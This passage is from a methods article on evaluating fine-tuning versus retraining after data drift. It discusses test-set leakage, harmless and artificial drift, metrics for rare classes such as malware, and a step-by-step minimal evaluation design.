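If some test samples were in the old training data, the fine-tuned model can score well on them by having memorized them. Suppose 30% of the test customers were also in the old data. The fine-tuned model is 95% accurate on them and 80% accurate on the others, which averages 84.5%. A model trained only on new customers is 81% accurate on both groups. Fine-tuning appears to be 3.5 points better, but it is a point worse on customers who weren't in the old data.

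Public pretrained weights carry the same risk. Shahriar measured the largest lead, 17.5 points after the longer cold start, on Tiny ImageNet, whose images and classes come from ImageNet. The pretrained network had already learned these classes and may have seen some of the same images. Tiny ImageNet also has more classes than the CIFAR datasets, so the overlap may explain only part of the lead.

Overlap within the training data is less serious. Ji and colleagues drew the images for each period independently, so any two periods share roughly 500 original images, before the artificial changes. Based on the sizes of the draws, about 29% of the new CIFAR-10 images had already appeared in at least one earlier period, but none of the test images had. Because of these repeats, the older data contain fewer additional images than their number suggests, which if anything makes them less useful.

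Removing exact copies helps, but near-copies and repeated records of the same person matter too. If the model will serve new patients, customers or devices, the team should keep all records from each one on the same side of the split. If it will mostly serve existing ones, some overlap is realistic, and the team should report accuracy separately for seen and unseen people.

### Drift that does no harm

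Suppose an old model is 90% accurate both before and after a change in the inputs. Fine-tuning leaves it at 90%, while retraining on only the new data reaches 80%. If a paper reports only the results of fine-tuning and retraining, fine-tuning would appear to have gained 10 points, although the change hadn't lowered the old model's accuracy.

This risk is common because large datasets make tiny changes detectable. Dasari found the 190 shifted features in the fraud data with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the test used all 590,000 transactions, half from each period, a gap of about half a percentage point was enough to be significant at the 0.001 level. Such a result is weak evidence that the model will make more mistakes.

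Dasari therefore screened five real datasets before using them. The model had to be able to learn the task, the data had to change over time, and the change had to reduce accuracy in at least three separately built streams. Three datasets failed. In the fraud data, the shift did not consistently reduce accuracy. In the wind farm records, the years with enough positive labels were too close together to give independent comparisons. In the pump sensor data, the model was at least 99.97% accurate before and after an artificial drift, which left no room for any method to do better.

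Leest and colleagues show the same problem in a simulated case where a model predicts which customers will leave a music service. In the sixth week, a join with the customer profiles failed for a large share of the records, but fixing it would hardly have improved the predictions. An error in the payment codes mattered more. In the twelfth week, restoring an outdated table of customer activity would have lowered the F1 score.

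Measuring the unchanged model's accuracy on labelled new data first solves this problem. However, if researchers then keep only the datasets where accuracy falls, their comparison can show which update works best after harmful drift, but not how often a deployed model needs an update.

### Artificial drift

Researchers who create a drift know exactly when it happens and what changes, but their choice of drift also determines which methods can succeed. For example, a label swap favours methods that reuse the old features, whereas a real drift may change the images, the classes and the labelling rule together.

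The results of Ji and colleagues show that the ranking of methods can differ between datasets. They also tried invariant risk minimisation, a form of pooled training that looks for features that work equally well in every period. Fine-tuning beat it on all five artificial sequences, by 3 to 37 points. On the real yearbook photographs, invariant risk minimisation led by 93% to 89%, although part of this gap comes from the one network whose fine-tuning failed. Ji and colleagues say that their sequences do not cover all the ways data change over time.

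Drift can be artificial even when the records are real. Dasari's loan and network data contain real differences between periods, but Dasari simulated the abrupt, gradual and recurring patterns. The very low accuracy of the frozen models on these streams therefore partly reflects the strength of the simulated change. At least one test should use drift that actually occurred, with its original timing.

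### Overall accuracy when one class is rare

If 10% of apps are malicious, a program that labels every app harmless is 90% accurate. It gets a low F1 score for detecting malware, but F1 can still hide a difference that matters to users. The next table compares cold and warm starts of the malware detector from Chen and colleagues that used CADE to select 50 apps a month on the older dataset. The counts and accuracies are calculated from their reported average error rates, assuming 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious.

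| | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps missed | 17 | 14 |
| Harmless apps flagged | 8 | 13 |
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| F1 score | 86.4% | 86.3% |

The fine-tuned and retrained models have nearly the same accuracy and F1, but the fine-tuned model misses fewer malicious apps and raises more false alarms. Changing the decision threshold might produce the same trade-off in either model, so a fair comparison measures the share of malware each catches at the same false-alarm rate. If there are more than two classes, the comparison should also include accuracy for each class, because an average can hide a drop in accuracy on classes missing from the new samples.

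Rare classes also need larger test sets. To measure a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 points, the team needs about 60 malicious apps. That means labelling about 600 random apps if 10% are malware, or about 3,000 if 2% are. The team can save work by labelling extra samples that are likely to be malicious, but it then has to reweight the results to match the true class shares and correct for how it chose the samples.

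### A minimal design

Sixty labels are too few for repeated draws, a validation set and a useful test set. A team with a labelled archive can instead compare the methods on an earlier drift, treating only 60 labels from that period as available and testing on the rest. The next drift may be different, but the team can at least learn which methods work on this kind of data.

1. Put the data in time order: old data, new samples, validation samples, then test samples. Train the old model on the first part only. Remove duplicates, and keep each person or device in one part if the model will serve new ones.
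2. Choose the main measure and the smallest gain worth having, such as 3 points, before training anything.
3. Test the unchanged model. If its errors have not increased, the drift is probably harmless, and this period cannot show how well an update repairs a model. If they have, check for pipeline faults before going on.
4. Compare five options: the unchanged model, the recalibrated model, fine-tuning, new-data-only retraining and pooled retraining. Leave out the last only if the old data would not be available in practice.
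5. Draw 60 new samples five times, and give every method the same draws. Try three learning rates for each of the three methods that train weights, which takes 45 runs. Include higher rates for the cold starts, and let each run continue until the validation loss stops falling.
6. Use a test set large enough for the chosen gain. If two models disagree on 13% of samples, about 550 test samples give a 95% interval of 3 points either way. A rare class may require more.
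7. Report the difference between methods for every draw, with its average and interval, alongside the error rates for each class and the training time. If the interval includes both zero and the smallest useful gain, the comparison has not settled the question, and the team needs more draws or more test samples.
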